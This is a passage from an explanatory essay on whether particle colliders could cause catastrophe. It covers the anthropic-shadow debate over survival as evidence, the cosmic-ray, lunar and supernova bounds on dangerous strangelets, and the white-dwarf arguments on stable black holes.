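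### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to natural disasters in general. Their example is a supervolcano with a one-in-two chance of erupting in a given million years and a one-in-ten chance that humanity survives an eruption. Out of a million inhabited planets, 500,000 would have no eruption, and 50,000 of the rest would still have people after one. Of the 550,000 planets still inhabited, one in eleven would have an eruption in its past. The true chance was one in two, so the survivors' records would understate it by a factor of 5.5.

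In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history can't support any confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone, such as vacuum decay, their main example. They wrote that Hut and Rees's argument "should provide us no comfort", and that CERN's 2008 review had repeated the mistake by appealing to the age of the Solar System.

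The best argument in "Anthropic Shadow" is that survivors can observe only a history that allowed them to survive. No one could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck the Earth in the last million years, however common such asteroids were, because the impact would have left no one to look for it. The paper calls this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. Similarly, a catch from a fishing net with six-inch holes can't show how many small fish are in the pond.

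Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that survival is ordinary evidence. He imagined Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived whatever happened on Earth. Jill learns that the Earth has gone through very many generations without a fatal eruption. She should obviously conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, because otherwise the Earth would probably be dead. Jack knows everything about the Earth that she does. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either fact could be evidence about volcanoes.

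Thomas considers the fishing net a misleading analogy because whether the Earth still has people on it depends on how often eruptions happen, while the size of a net's holes normally has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. In the example of the two groups of planets, Jill is asking about one particular planet. That planet is 999 times likelier to survive if the process is safe, even though somebody may survive somewhere in either case.

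Thomas also explained why the factor of 5.5 is wrong. Suppose that people on a planet have survived a hundred of these million-year periods and its rocks record nine eruptions, or about one every eleven periods. As Ćirković and colleagues said, survivors would typically find such a record if the true chance of an eruption in each period were one in two. But the people would have only about one chance in 10²⁶ of surviving all hundred periods at that rate, compared with about one in 5,000 if the true chance were one in eleven. Surviving so long is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas showed that this cancels the effect of the filtering, so the frequency in the rocks is a fair guide to the true chance.

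Thomas's argument makes the contestable assumption that people should match their expectations to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever live. Some theories about reasoning from one's own existence deny this. Suppose someone knows they exist but not who they are. Learning that they are Jack should make them favour worlds with fewer people, since they were less likely to be Jack in a world with more. Disasters reduce the number of people, so learning this could also change their view of how common disasters are. Thomas preferred to keep the ordinary rule about chances and accept whatever follows for someone so strangely ignorant, but he expected disagreement.

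He seems to be right, because the alternative makes even a coin toss hard to reason about if the result affects how many people will live. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, supports part of the case with a different argument, that selection effects can arise for any kind of thing and need no special logic for observers. Reasoning about observers can also lead to strange conclusions. *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009) describes an argument that space must decay fairly soon by cosmic standards, because otherwise random fluctuations in an endlessly expanding universe would produce so many short-lived, isolated observers that ordinary ones like us would be extremely unusual.

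Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, accepted that the selection effect exists and measured how much it could distort a record of survival. They estimated from our species' 200,000 years of existence that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They then modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past.

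If that ability comes from a single chance event, the bias weakens their bounds by less than a factor of two, even when the event would take billions of years on average. The reason resembles Tegmark and Bostrom's. In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop the ability must do so quickly, so they have a short history. A long history becomes worthless as evidence only if the ability takes a fixed, long time to develop and can almost never appear early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. Thomas thought even this concession was unnecessary, since a species known to have needed a long time to develop has also survived that long.

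For colliders, the choice between these views changes very little. Thomas repeated Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation using only the fact that no bubble has reached us in 13.7 billion years. He found, at 95% confidence, that vacuum decay strikes a given place less than once in 4.5 billion years on average, compared with their 2.5 billion. Correcting for the selection effect would therefore weaken the bounds from our past light cone by roughly a factor of two. The weakest of those bounds, which is for lead collisions at the LHC and assumes heavy nuclei are as rare as Okun allowed, would go from one in two billion to about one in a billion.

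## Strangelets: when natural and laboratory collisions differ

The speed of a collision's products matters a great deal for strangelets, unlike for vacuum decay. Cosmic rays mostly make fast particles, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it started to grow, so the third premise of the cosmic-ray argument is seriously doubtful for strangelets.

### Strange matter

Quarks of the same type cannot share a quantum state. When up and down quarks crowd together, they fill the states with the lowest energy, and the rest have to go into higher ones. Strange quarks have low-energy states of their own, so a dense lump could have fewer quarks in high-energy states if some of its up and down quarks turned into strange ones. But strange quarks are heavier, so making them takes energy. A. R. Bodmer in 1971 and Witten in 1984 suggested that the lump might still end up with less energy overall,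 which would make strange matter more stable than iron. Ordinary nuclei would survive even then, because changing just one or two quarks makes a nucleus heavier, and an iron nucleus would have to turn dozens of quarks strange at the same moment.

A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, survive in small lumps, carry a negative charge and be produced in a collision. Bulk stability is the most plausible of these four conditions. Jaffe and colleagues called it unlikely but not impossible, since rough calculations allow it only if confining quarks takes less energy than physicists usually assume. The question is still open. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Das, 2025) describes the unusually light neutron star in the remnant HESS J1731-347, about 0.77 times the Sun's mass, as a strong candidate for a star made of strange quarks.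 But according to *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025), extensive searches have found no definitive evidence of strangelets.

Small lumps are less stable than large ones because a larger share of their quarks is near the surface. Physicists give a lump's size as its mass number, A, which counts three quarks as one proton or neutron. Ellis and colleagues estimate that surface effects add about 50 MeV (million electron volts) of energy per unit of A to a lump with A = 20, and 85 MeV to one with A = 10. These are large amounts compared with the binding energy of an ordinary nucleus, which is only about 7 MeV per proton or neutron. Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus similarly found in 2000 that light strangelets are extremely unstable and heavy ones are difficult to make in a collision, Scientific American reported.

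A strangelet's charge depends on its mix of quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of all three add up to zero. Strange quarks are heavier, so they should be slightly scarcer, which leaves a small positive charge. But the forces between quarks in such matter are repulsive on average, and less so for strange quarks. If this repulsion were strong enough, strange quarks would outnumber the others and the charge would turn negative. Repulsion that strong would also tend to push the matter apart, so Jaffe and colleagues considered a negative charge extremely unlikely. Ellis and colleagues agreed, though they conceded that nobody has rigorously proved it.

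### How a strangelet would grow

Suppose a collision did make a small, negatively charged strangelet that came to rest in one of the collider's magnets. It would be attracted to a nearby nucleus, which is positively charged, and would drop through smaller and smaller orbits until it touched the nucleus. It would then absorb several of the nucleus's protons and neutrons and release energy. The protons would make the strangelet positive, so it would repel other nuclei. But if its most stable state were negative, its quarks would capture electrons from the surroundings until it was negative again. It would then attract another nucleus, and the cycle would repeat.

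Each quark might take a long time to capture an electron, but a larger strangelet has more quarks to capture them, so growth would be exponential. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram the strangelet would be too heavy for the surrounding material to support and would sink to the centre of the Earth. By 1.5 billionths of a gram it would be wider than an atom. From then on, gravity and the random motion of atoms could keep it growing even without electrical attraction.

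A strangelet might stop growing early if it reached a size at which a positive charge is stable, if it met a gap in the range of stable sizes that it couldn't cross, or if the energy of a capture broke it apart. Jaffe and colleagues could neither confirm nor exclude any of these possibilities. They wrote that they knew of "no absolute barrier" to rapid growth, so they could not base the case for safety on a strangelet failing to grow.

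A positively charged strangelet would collect electrons and behave like the nucleus of an odd, heavy atom. Wagner had suggested to the reviewers that it might still fuse with light elements. They calculated a fusion rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second for a strangelet containing all the matter of two gold nuclei, with a charge of six, in contact with hydrogen at room temperature.

Kent argued that even a positive strangelet might grow inside the Sun, where pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion. Someone would have to take it there, but he pointed out that space probes sometimes carry parts reused from particle detectors. He thought the danger was small but said that any contaminated material would need careful handling.

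### An ice cube in a furnace

The strongest theoretical objection is that colliders are very poorly suited to making strangelets. Strangelets, like nuclei, would be bound by tens of MeV at most, while the matter in a heavy-ion collision reaches temperatures equivalent to more than 100 MeV. Forming a strangelet there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace, a comparison that Jaffe and colleagues repeated and CERN's reviewers later used.

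A strangelet needs many strange quarks and a surplus of matter over antimatter, and these also tend to be in different places. Strange quarks form mostly in the middle of the collision, but most of the surplus matter stays in the fragments that continue along the beams. A negatively charged strangelet is even harder to form because it needs more strange quarks. A strangelet with A = 20 contains 60 quarks, of which 12 must be strange for a charge of +4 and 22 for a charge of −1.

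Jaffe and colleagues estimated strangelet production with a coalescence model, in which particles that leave the collision close together and at similar speeds stick together. They used data from the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold nuclei at stationary targets. Each extra proton or neutron in a clump multiplied the yield by about 0.02, and they assumed a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. A collision produces about one deuteron, a nucleus with A = 2. A strangelet with A = 20 and a charge of −1 has 18 more particles than a deuteron and contains 22 strange quarks, so the expected yield is about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

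At one dangerous strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions, the chance of making one in RHIC's planned 2×10¹¹ collisions was about 2×10⁻³⁵. One assumption pushed this estimate upward, namely that every clump with the right composition would turn into strange matter. The AGS data also suggested that the factor for strangeness might be as low as 0.03, which would reduce the yield to about 10⁻⁶⁴. But the model extends a pattern found in light nuclei to much heavier objects that nobody has observed, so the exponent is less reliable than the conclusion that the yield is tiny.

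A thermal model, which treats the particles as a gas in equilibrium, gave a similar result. Even a positively charged strangelet with A = 20 and only 16 strange quarks would appear about once in 2×10²⁷ collisions. Both models predicted fewer strangelets at higher energies, so RHIC should have been less likely to make one than the AGS.

The exception was a speculative mechanism called strangeness distillation. It starts with a hot plasma with many more quarks than antiquarks. Strange quarks and strange antiquarks form in equal numbers, but the strange antiquarks can easily pair with the plentiful up and down quarks. If the plasma cooled by slowly evaporating particles from its surface, these pairs would carry away the strange antiquarks and leave a lump rich in strange quarks. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that this happens, because the evidence suggested that the plasma expands too quickly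 to evaporate.

Dar and colleagues also found it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet, but they didn't think existing theory could settle the question. They wanted a bound that depended on theory as little as possible.

### Strangelets on the Moon

Dar and colleagues first calculated a bound from the Moon's survival, counting only collisions between lead nuclei. This put the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years of running at no more than about one in a thousand, which they did not find reassuring. Including asteroids and distant stars made the bound far tighter, but all these bounds had the same flaw.

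When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon with the same collision energy as at RHIC, the centre of mass moves at about 99.995% of the speed of light. A strangelet created at rest in the centre-of-mass frame would therefore enter the Moon at that speed. For every three quarks it contained, its kinetic energy would be more than 10,000 times the energy that binds a proton or neutron in a nucleus. An identical strangelet made at RHIC would be almost at rest in the laboratory.

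Jaffe and colleagues calculated the chance that a strangelet with A = 20 and a charge of −1 would stop in lunar soil without hitting a nucleus and breaking up. They found it to be e^(−350(γ − 1)), where γ is the strangelet's total energy divided by its rest energy. The chance is about one in six at a tenth of the speed of light, one in 1,400 at a fifth, and 3×10⁻²⁴ at half. At γ = 100, the value for the collision just described, it is around 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for any number of cosmic rays to offset.

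The same flaw weakens the evidence from earlier accelerators. According to Dar and colleagues, CERN's NA50 experiment had made as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would make between gold nuclei in a century, and these had not destroyed the Earth. But NA50 fired its beam at a stationary target, so a strangelet at rest in the collision's centre-of-mass frame would have been moving fast through the laboratory. The collisions were also less energetic than RHIC's.

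The lunar argument can still work if collisions produce strangelets at a range of speeds. Jaffe and colleagues expected most of them to move at close to the speed of one of the two original nuclei, as the surplus matter does. In a collision on the Moon, one nucleus is at rest, so a few strangelets should be slow enough to survive. They assumed production near the target is proportional to yᵃe^(−by), where y is a measure of speed relative to the target, and a and b are constants. A larger a means fewer slow strangelets.

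They tried values of a from 1 to 4. With a = 4, about 5×10⁻⁸ of the strangelets made on the Moon would survive, compared with about 2% of those made at RHIC. A strangelet made on the Moon is therefore a few hundred thousand times less likely to survive, a factor they rounded up to a million. The Moon's history contains about 2×10²² iron-iron collisions at RHIC's energy, and dividing by a million leaves an effective 2×10¹⁶. Dividing RHIC's 2×10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a bound of 10⁻⁵. The review worked through four cases in this way, counting any nucleus with more than 70 protons as gold.

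| Case | Collision on the Moon | Energy matched | Number in five billion years | Risk bound for RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Iron hitting iron | AGS | 10²⁸ | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| II | Iron hitting iron | RHIC | 2×10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| III | Gold hitting iron | AGS | 10²³ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| IV | Gold hitting iron | RHIC | 2×10¹⁷ | 1 (no bound) |

These are upper limits on the risk over RHIC's planned lifetime, though readers would later mistake such figures for estimates. Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest limit very seriously because they thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold and that strangelets were more likely to form at the AGS's energy. If only gold collisions at RHIC's energy count as comparable, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit. If strangelets form only at rest in the centre-of-mass frame, as Dar and colleagues assumed for their worst case, none of the four limits applies.

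Kent pointed out that the bounds can fail even without that assumption. The target is iron in every case, while RHIC collides gold with gold. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, the Moon gives no useful bound, however fast the products move. He also questioned why a should not exceed 4. If the trend in the calculated values continued, a = 6 would weaken the bound from 10⁻⁵ to a few per cent.

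Later results from RHIC make the lunar argument more credible than it was in 1999. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the thermal model that fits gold collisions also fits these. The particles RHIC produced had a range of speeds similar to or wider than the one Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. This evidence is still indirect, because these were all ordinary particles and a strangelet might form differently.

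### Head-on collisions in space

Dar and colleagues repaired the argument by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. If two of them have nearly equal energies and travel in nearly opposite directions, their combined momentum almost cancels, as in a collider, and whatever they produce moves slowly.

1. Dar and colleagues counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead, at or above RHIC's energy, whose centre of mass moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. They expected a strangelet slower than this to have a fair chance of surviving a collision with another nucleus.
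2. They let p be the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Over ten billion years, these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. Magnetic fields would trap the strangelets, and thin interstellar gas would bring them to rest within about five million years.
3. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of space, so each new star would contain about 10¹⁶p strangelets on average.
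4. A strangelet that could consume the Earth could also consume a star. The energy released would be about a hundred times what a supernova emits as light and the motion of its debris.
5. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would notice if strangelets added another 50%, and this requires p to be below 10⁻¹⁹.

For ten years of RHIC, or 2×10¹¹ collisions, the bound is 2×10⁻⁸. Dar and colleagues expressed this by concluding that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

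They also considered whether a strangelet might consume a star too slowly to look like a supernova. They roughly estimated that consuming a star like the Sun would take 130 years. If it took longer, the converting stars would still add light to their galaxy, and even a conversion lasting ten billion years would give the same limit on p. Their most pessimistic assumption, that a star takes a hundred times as long to consume as the Earth, weakens the bound by a factor of 100.

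Jaffe and colleagues thought these assumptions far too cautious. If iron collisions produce strangelets as readily as lead collisions, and the AGS's energy is enough to produce them, then far more collisions count and the same method gives a bound below 10⁻²¹.

The method is much weaker for the LHC, whose lead nuclei have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold. Cosmic rays become rarer so quickly with energy that the safety margin is about 53,000 times smaller. With as many collisions as at RHIC, the bound for ten years would be only about one in a thousand. Dar and colleagues gave the factor of 53,000 but not this bound, and advised either improving the limits based on stars or relying more on theory. Counting collisions between iron nuclei would strengthen the bound by about eleven orders of magnitude, but the argument would again depend on iron being a good substitute for lead.

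### A strangelet that decays in time

The supernova argument also has a gap, because millions of years can pass between a collision in space and the birth of a star from the same gas. A strangelet that decayed during that time would not harm the star. A strangelet made at RHIC would need to survive only about 10⁻⁷ seconds to leave the detector and come to rest in solid material, where it could start absorbing nuclei and grow into something more stable. If strangelets had a lifetime between these limits, RHIC might be dangerous even though the night sky looked normal. Kent and Wagner raised this possibility in letters to the reviewers, who discussed it in their revised paper of 2000.

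This scenario requires an unusual kind of strangelet. The relevant decay is one in which the strangelet emits protons or neutrons and shrinks. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that this would usually take less than 10⁻⁸ seconds, with 10⁻⁷ seconds near the top of their range. A strangelet that lasted that long would probably have to be larger, and therefore harder to make. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that the supernova argument still depends on an assumption about the strangelet's lifetime.

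Kent, who described his paper as the work of a devil's advocate, found other gaps. The number of collisions in space that count toward the bound is proportional to the cube of the speed below which strangelets survive. If that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the bound would be a thousand times weaker. Strangelets drifting in space would meet mostly hydrogen, and absorbing it might make them harmless, whereas absorbing heavier nuclei on Earth might make them grow. Recoil from repeated decays might also speed up strangelets in space until a collision destroyed them.

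He also objected more generally that every bound depends on both observation and assumptions about how strangelets form, travel and decay. A bound of one in a billion is no more reliable than those assumptions, and even a one-in-a-million chance that one of them is wrong would be alarmingly high with the whole Earth at stake.

The lifetime loophole does not affect the Moon argument, because a strangelet there has to survive only as long as it would at RHIC. Dangerous strangelets could escape both arguments only if they decayed before stars formed and also met one of three conditions: they formed only at rest in the centre-of-mass frame, they formed only when two very heavy nuclei collided, or they were at least much scarcer at low speeds than Jaffe and colleagues assumed. Nobody has proposed a physical reason why strangelets would have both properties, but no observation of nature rules out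 the combination, and the revised review acknowledged that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

As Jaffe and colleagues stressed, none of these loopholes makes a dangerous strangelet more likely. A critic who proposes a lifetime that evades the bounds must still explain why the strangelet would be negatively charged and how a collision that hot could produce it. But physicists dismiss the loopholes as contrived because of their beliefs about heavy-ion collisions. Those beliefs already supported the theoretical case, so the bounds add little independent support.

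### What the colliders found

Experiments at RHIC and the LHC have since tested the theory repeatedly by measuring how heavy-ion collisions make particles. The RHIC results counted heavily against distillation. Ellis and colleagues reported that the plasma expands at about half the speed of light and falls apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds, far too quickly for slow evaporation. The plasma also has only a small surplus of quarks over antiquarks, and this surplus shrinks as the collision energy rises.

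The thermal model fitted the data well, including the data on particles with three strange quarks. It predicts that each extra proton or neutron in a nucleus multiplies the yield by e^(−(m − μ)/T), where m is the mass of a proton or neutron (about 938 MeV), T is the temperature and μ reflects the surplus of matter. At 165 MeV and almost no surplus, each extra particle reduces the yield by a factor of about 290. A nucleus with A = 10 is then about 3×10⁻²⁵ times as common as single protons and neutrons, and one with A = 20 about 10⁻⁴⁹ times. Ellis and colleagues estimate a chance of around 10⁻¹³ that the LHC's entire heavy-ion programme would make even one ordinary nucleus with A = 10 in this way. A strangelet of that size should be rarer still.

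Experiments at the LHC have tested this formula on light nuclei. *Production of ⁴He and ⁴H̅e̅ in Pb-Pb collisions* (2017) found that each added particle made a nucleus about 300 times rarer, almost exactly as predicted. Earlier experiments had found a factor of about 50 at the AGS and about 300 at CERN's older, lower-energy accelerator. Heavier nuclei therefore became much harder to produce as collision energy rose above that of the AGS, but the effect seems to have levelled off well below LHC energies.

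The ALICE Collaboration (2023), in *Measurement of (anti)alpha production in central Pb–Pb collisions*, studied helium nuclei and their antimatter counterparts, the heaviest nuclei measured at the LHC up to then. The thermal model described the yields well, with a temperature of about 156.5 MeV and no measurable surplus of matter over antimatter. Coalescence calculations tended to predict too few of these nuclei. This is a reason not to take the coalescence figure of 10⁻⁴⁶ literally, but the thermal model leads to a similarly tiny number.

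The closest thing to a strangelet that these collisions are known to produce is a hypernucleus, an ordinary nucleus except that one of its particles contains a strange quark. *First measurement of A = 4 (anti)hypernuclei at the LHC* (ALICE Collaboration, 2024) reports that, in 108 million of the most head-on lead collisions, hypernuclei with four particles (A = 4) appeared about once per million collisions. This rate agrees with the thermal model when the calculation includes the hypernuclei's excited states. Hypernuclei decay within a few hundred trillionths of a second. Adding sixteen more particles, each lowering the rate by a factor of 300, would reduce it from one in a million to about 10⁻⁴⁶, even without accounting for the other 21 strange quarks that a dangerous strangelet would need.

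Physicists have also looked for strangelets directly. In *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*, Armstrong, Barish and colleagues sampled about 30 billion head-on collisions at the AGS and found no strangelets with mass numbers up to 100. The same experiment also searched specifically for negatively charged strangelets, the dangerous kind. *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS* reported no clear evidence of strangelets with charges of −1 or −2, and set an upper limit of about one per hundred million head-on collisions.

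Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues searched for strangelets at RHIC with detectors 18 metres from the collision point, behind magnets that deflect ordinary charged fragments (*Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*). A strangelet has so little charge for its mass that it would fly almost straight through the magnets and deposit a large amount of energy in one spot. The team found none in 61 million head-on gold collisions, which puts the upper limit on production between a few per million collisions and a few per ten million. The search covered strangelets that lived as little as a tenth of a billionth of a second. But they looked for strangelets flying along the beam, and the worst case Dar and colleagues considered involves slow ones.

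These searches could not have shown that RHIC was safe. Even the AGS limit, applied to RHIC's planned collisions, would allow about 200 strangelets, and one dangerous strangelet would be enough. The measurements of ordinary nuclei are better evidence, because they test the mechanism that makes the expected number of strangelets so small. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* reports that the first heavy-ion data from the LHC confirmed the key ingredients of its strangelet limit.

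Critics think that searching for strangelets contradicts these assurances. Heavy Ion Alert, a campaign group concerned about lead collisions at the LHC, cites a 2005 workshop talk called "Strangelet hunt at CMS", which refers to one of the LHC's main detectors. Physicists can look for strangelets without expecting to find them, and a positively charged strangelet would be an exciting discovery that posed no danger to the Earth. Still, physicists who look for strangelets while telling the public that they are impossible to make should explain which kind they mean and how unlikely they think it is.

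RHIC's final run recorded 40 billion gold collisions, a fifth of the number once planned for its whole lifetime, along with low-energy collisions against a fixed target. Brookhaven National Laboratory expects RHIC's data to keep yielding discoveries for at least another decade.

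## Black holes: the argument rebuilt on dense stars

Speed matters for black holes too, because a fast, neutral black hole would pass straight through the Earth. Under ordinary gravity, however, collider collisions could not make a black hole at all. Matter becomes a black hole when it fits inside its Schwarzschild radius, which is proportional to its mass. RHIC's gold collisions fell short of this by a factor of 10²², and a simple estimate for the LHC gives a larger shortfall. The Schwarzschild radius for 14 TeV is about 4×10⁻⁵⁰ metres, and quantum mechanics prevents a collision from packing that much energy into a region much smaller than 10⁻²⁰ metres.

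### Gravity with hidden dimensions

The question reopened in 1998, when Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali tried to explain why gravity is so weak. They proposed that space has extra dimensions, curled up too small to notice, and that only gravity spreads into them. With d extra dimensions of size R, the pull between two particles falls off as 1/r^(2+d) at distances below R and as 1/r² beyond it. Gravity would be strong at very short range but seem weak to us because it had spread through the extra dimensions. In 1999 Lisa Randall and Raman Sundrum got a similar effect from a single extra dimension that is strongly curved, or "warped".

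Gravity normally becomes as strong as the other forces at about 10¹⁶ TeV. In these theories that energy could be as low as 1 TeV, in which case the LHC could make black holes, as many as one per second by some predictions. Most physicists considered this fascinating but somewhat unlikely.

The size of the hidden dimensions determines how fast a black hole could grow. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, calculated this size for a gravity scale of 1 TeV. They use D for the total number of spacetime dimensions, which is ordinarily four. For D = 6, the hidden dimensions would be about half a millimetre across. For D = 7 they would be 36 ångströms (one ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the size of an atom), and for D = 8 only a tenth of an ångström. A single flat extra dimension would be large enough that people would have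 noticed it, so D = 5 works only with warping. Ordinary gravity takes over at a crossover radius, which in the unwarped cases is five or six times the size of the hidden dimensions.

### Why a black hole should vanish

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that a black hole emits particles like a hot object, at a temperature inversely proportional to its radius. A black hole from the LHC would be so small, and therefore so hot, that it should disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Light would travel less than a thousandth of the width of a proton in that time. In *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2008), Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker found that a 10 TeV black hole would lose mass at least 10³⁰ times faster than it could absorb matter.

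The case for this radiation is still theoretical, and Hawking's original derivation used waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. Later derivations that avoid those waves give the same answer, as do models of flowing fluids in which sound cannot escape from a region, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Giddings and Mangano quote the physicist William Unruh, whose earlier work had raised doubts, as concluding that the effect is "almost certainly right" despite the "shaky derivation".

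Quantum mechanics gives a second reason to expect black holes to decay, independent of Hawking's calculation. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. If two quarks can merge into a black hole, the hole carries only the conserved quantities the quarks had, so it can turn back into quarks. The rates of the two processes are linked, so an object that collisions make easily should also decay quickly. Ellis and colleagues considered a possible exception, in which black holes appear in pairs with opposite amounts of some new conserved quantity. The lightest such hole would be stable, but it would immediately radiate away any ordinary matter it absorbed, so it could not grow.

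Giddings and Mangano found these arguments very strong. They then assumed the arguments were wrong and asked what a stable black hole would do.

### Charged holes stop, neutral ones don't

A cosmic ray that makes a 14 TeV black hole gives it an energy of at least 10⁸ GeV, more than 7,000 times its rest energy. Whether anything can stop it depends mainly on its electric charge. Most of these black holes would start out charged because they would form from charged quarks. A fast charged object loses energy in matter in a well-understood way, whatever it is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop black holes carrying a single unit of charge with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop ones with masses well above 100 TeV. The simple cosmic-ray argument therefore works for charged black holes. Other stars like the Sun would have stopped them too, and we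 could have survived the destruction of those stars.

A charged hole might lose its charge through the Schwinger effect, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles and the hole absorbs the one that cancels its charge. This quantum process is closely related to Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which one happens without the other. A dangerous black hole has to be both stable and neutral, which would require the Schwinger effect to happen without Hawking radiation. But Giddings and Mangano noted that the Schwinger effect takes place outside the hole's horizon, while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it, so some unknown property of horizons might conceivably block only the radiation.

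Without a fast way of shedding charge, a black hole would soon become positive, because it would absorb protons and neutrons more readily than electrons. Koch and colleagues estimated that its average charge would be at least 0.16 of an electron's if it lost charge no faster than it absorbed particles. An average charge of 0.04 would be enough for the Sun to stop a hole of about 1 TeV.

A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity and would collide with about one particle on its way through the Earth. In material of the Earth's average density, it would need about three million kilometres to slow down, more than 200 times the planet's diameter. The Sun couldn't stop it either. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore not evidence that neutral black holes are safe, so the argument used in 1999 fails for the kind that might be dangerous.

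Most black holes made at the LHC would also escape, since they would usually move faster than the 11 kilometres per second needed to leave the Earth. Giddings and Mangano put the chance that a given hole would be slow enough to stay at between roughly one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, depending on its mass. For masses above about 7 TeV, they expected the Earth to capture fewer than one hole over the LHC's lifetime, but they based their safety argument on what a captured hole would do.

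### Growing inside the Earth

A black hole moving at speed v through matter of density ρ gains mass at the rate πr²ρv, where r is the distance within which it can capture what it passes. At first the hole is far smaller than an atom, and r is the distance within which its gravity can overcome the electrical forces that hold a nucleus in place. Once r exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows in from all sides, and the speed of sound in the material limits the flow. Giddings and Mangano treated the Earth's interior as a frictionless liquid, which overstates how fast the hole could grow.

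In ordinary gravity r is proportional to the hole's mass in this second stage, so the growth rate rises with the square of the mass. A large hole grows very quickly, but a tiny one grows extremely slowly at first. Starting from a capture radius of one ångström, it would need about 600 billion years to consume the Earth, and the time is inversely proportional to the starting radius. Hidden dimensions can shorten this time because their stronger gravity speeds up the early growth that would otherwise be slow. The size the hole reaches during this faster growth depends on the crossover radius.

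If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms, a black hole's growth under ordinary gravity takes at least three billion years, and the transition just before it takes about as long. The total is slightly more than the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. Above 200 ångströms, the Earth could be destroyed much sooner. The calculation gives tens of thousands of years for D = 6, and it gives a few hundred thousand for the most extreme warped case with D = 5. Giddings and Mangano called these times "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

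### White dwarfs as detectors

The remaining cases require bodies that can stop a neutral black hole. A white dwarf packs roughly the Sun's mass into a volume like the Earth's. The slowing distance, three million kilometres in the Earth, is about 1.5 kilometres at the density of a white dwarf's core. A hole moving at nearly the speed of light needs many times that distance to stop, but a white dwarf is thousands of kilometres across.

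Giddings and Mangano expressed the requirement as the mass per square centimetre that a hole must pass through. For a 14 TeV hole, they calculated 0.7×10¹⁵ grams for D = 5, 6.5×10¹⁵ for D = 6 and 20×10¹⁵ for D = 7. A path through the centre of a white dwarf provides 13×10¹⁵ grams if the star has one solar mass and 38×10¹⁵ if it has 1.2. A white dwarf of one solar mass is therefore enough for D = 5 and 6, but for D = 7 the heaviest holes need a star above about 1.1 solar masses.

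Once a hole has stopped inside a white dwarf, the dense material makes it grow about 19,000 times faster than it would in the Earth. A hole that would take five billion years to consume the Earth would therefore consume the star in about 260,000 years. For crossover radii above about 15 ångströms, the star is destroyed in at most around five million years. The two branches of the argument overlap between 15 and 200 ångströms, which matters because the Earth branch gives a destruction time of about 80 billion years at 15 ångströms but has almost no margin at 200.

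| Spacetime dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (warped, largest crossover radius) | A few hundred thousand years | Decades, for a white dwarf |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Under 1,000 years, for a white dwarf |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Up to 80 million years, for a white dwarf |
| 8 to 11 | More than 100 billion years | Up to 10 million years, for a neutron star |

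Astronomers know of massive white dwarfs much older than this. Giddings and Mangano listed eight, including WD 1236-495, which has 1.1 times the Sun's mass, a magnetic field below 30,000 gauss and an age of at least a billion years. WD 0346-011 has 1.25 solar masses, a field below 120,000 gauss and an age of about 100 million years. WD 2159-754 looks like an even better example, with 1.17 solar masses and an age of 2.5 billion years, but another measurement gave it a lower mass.

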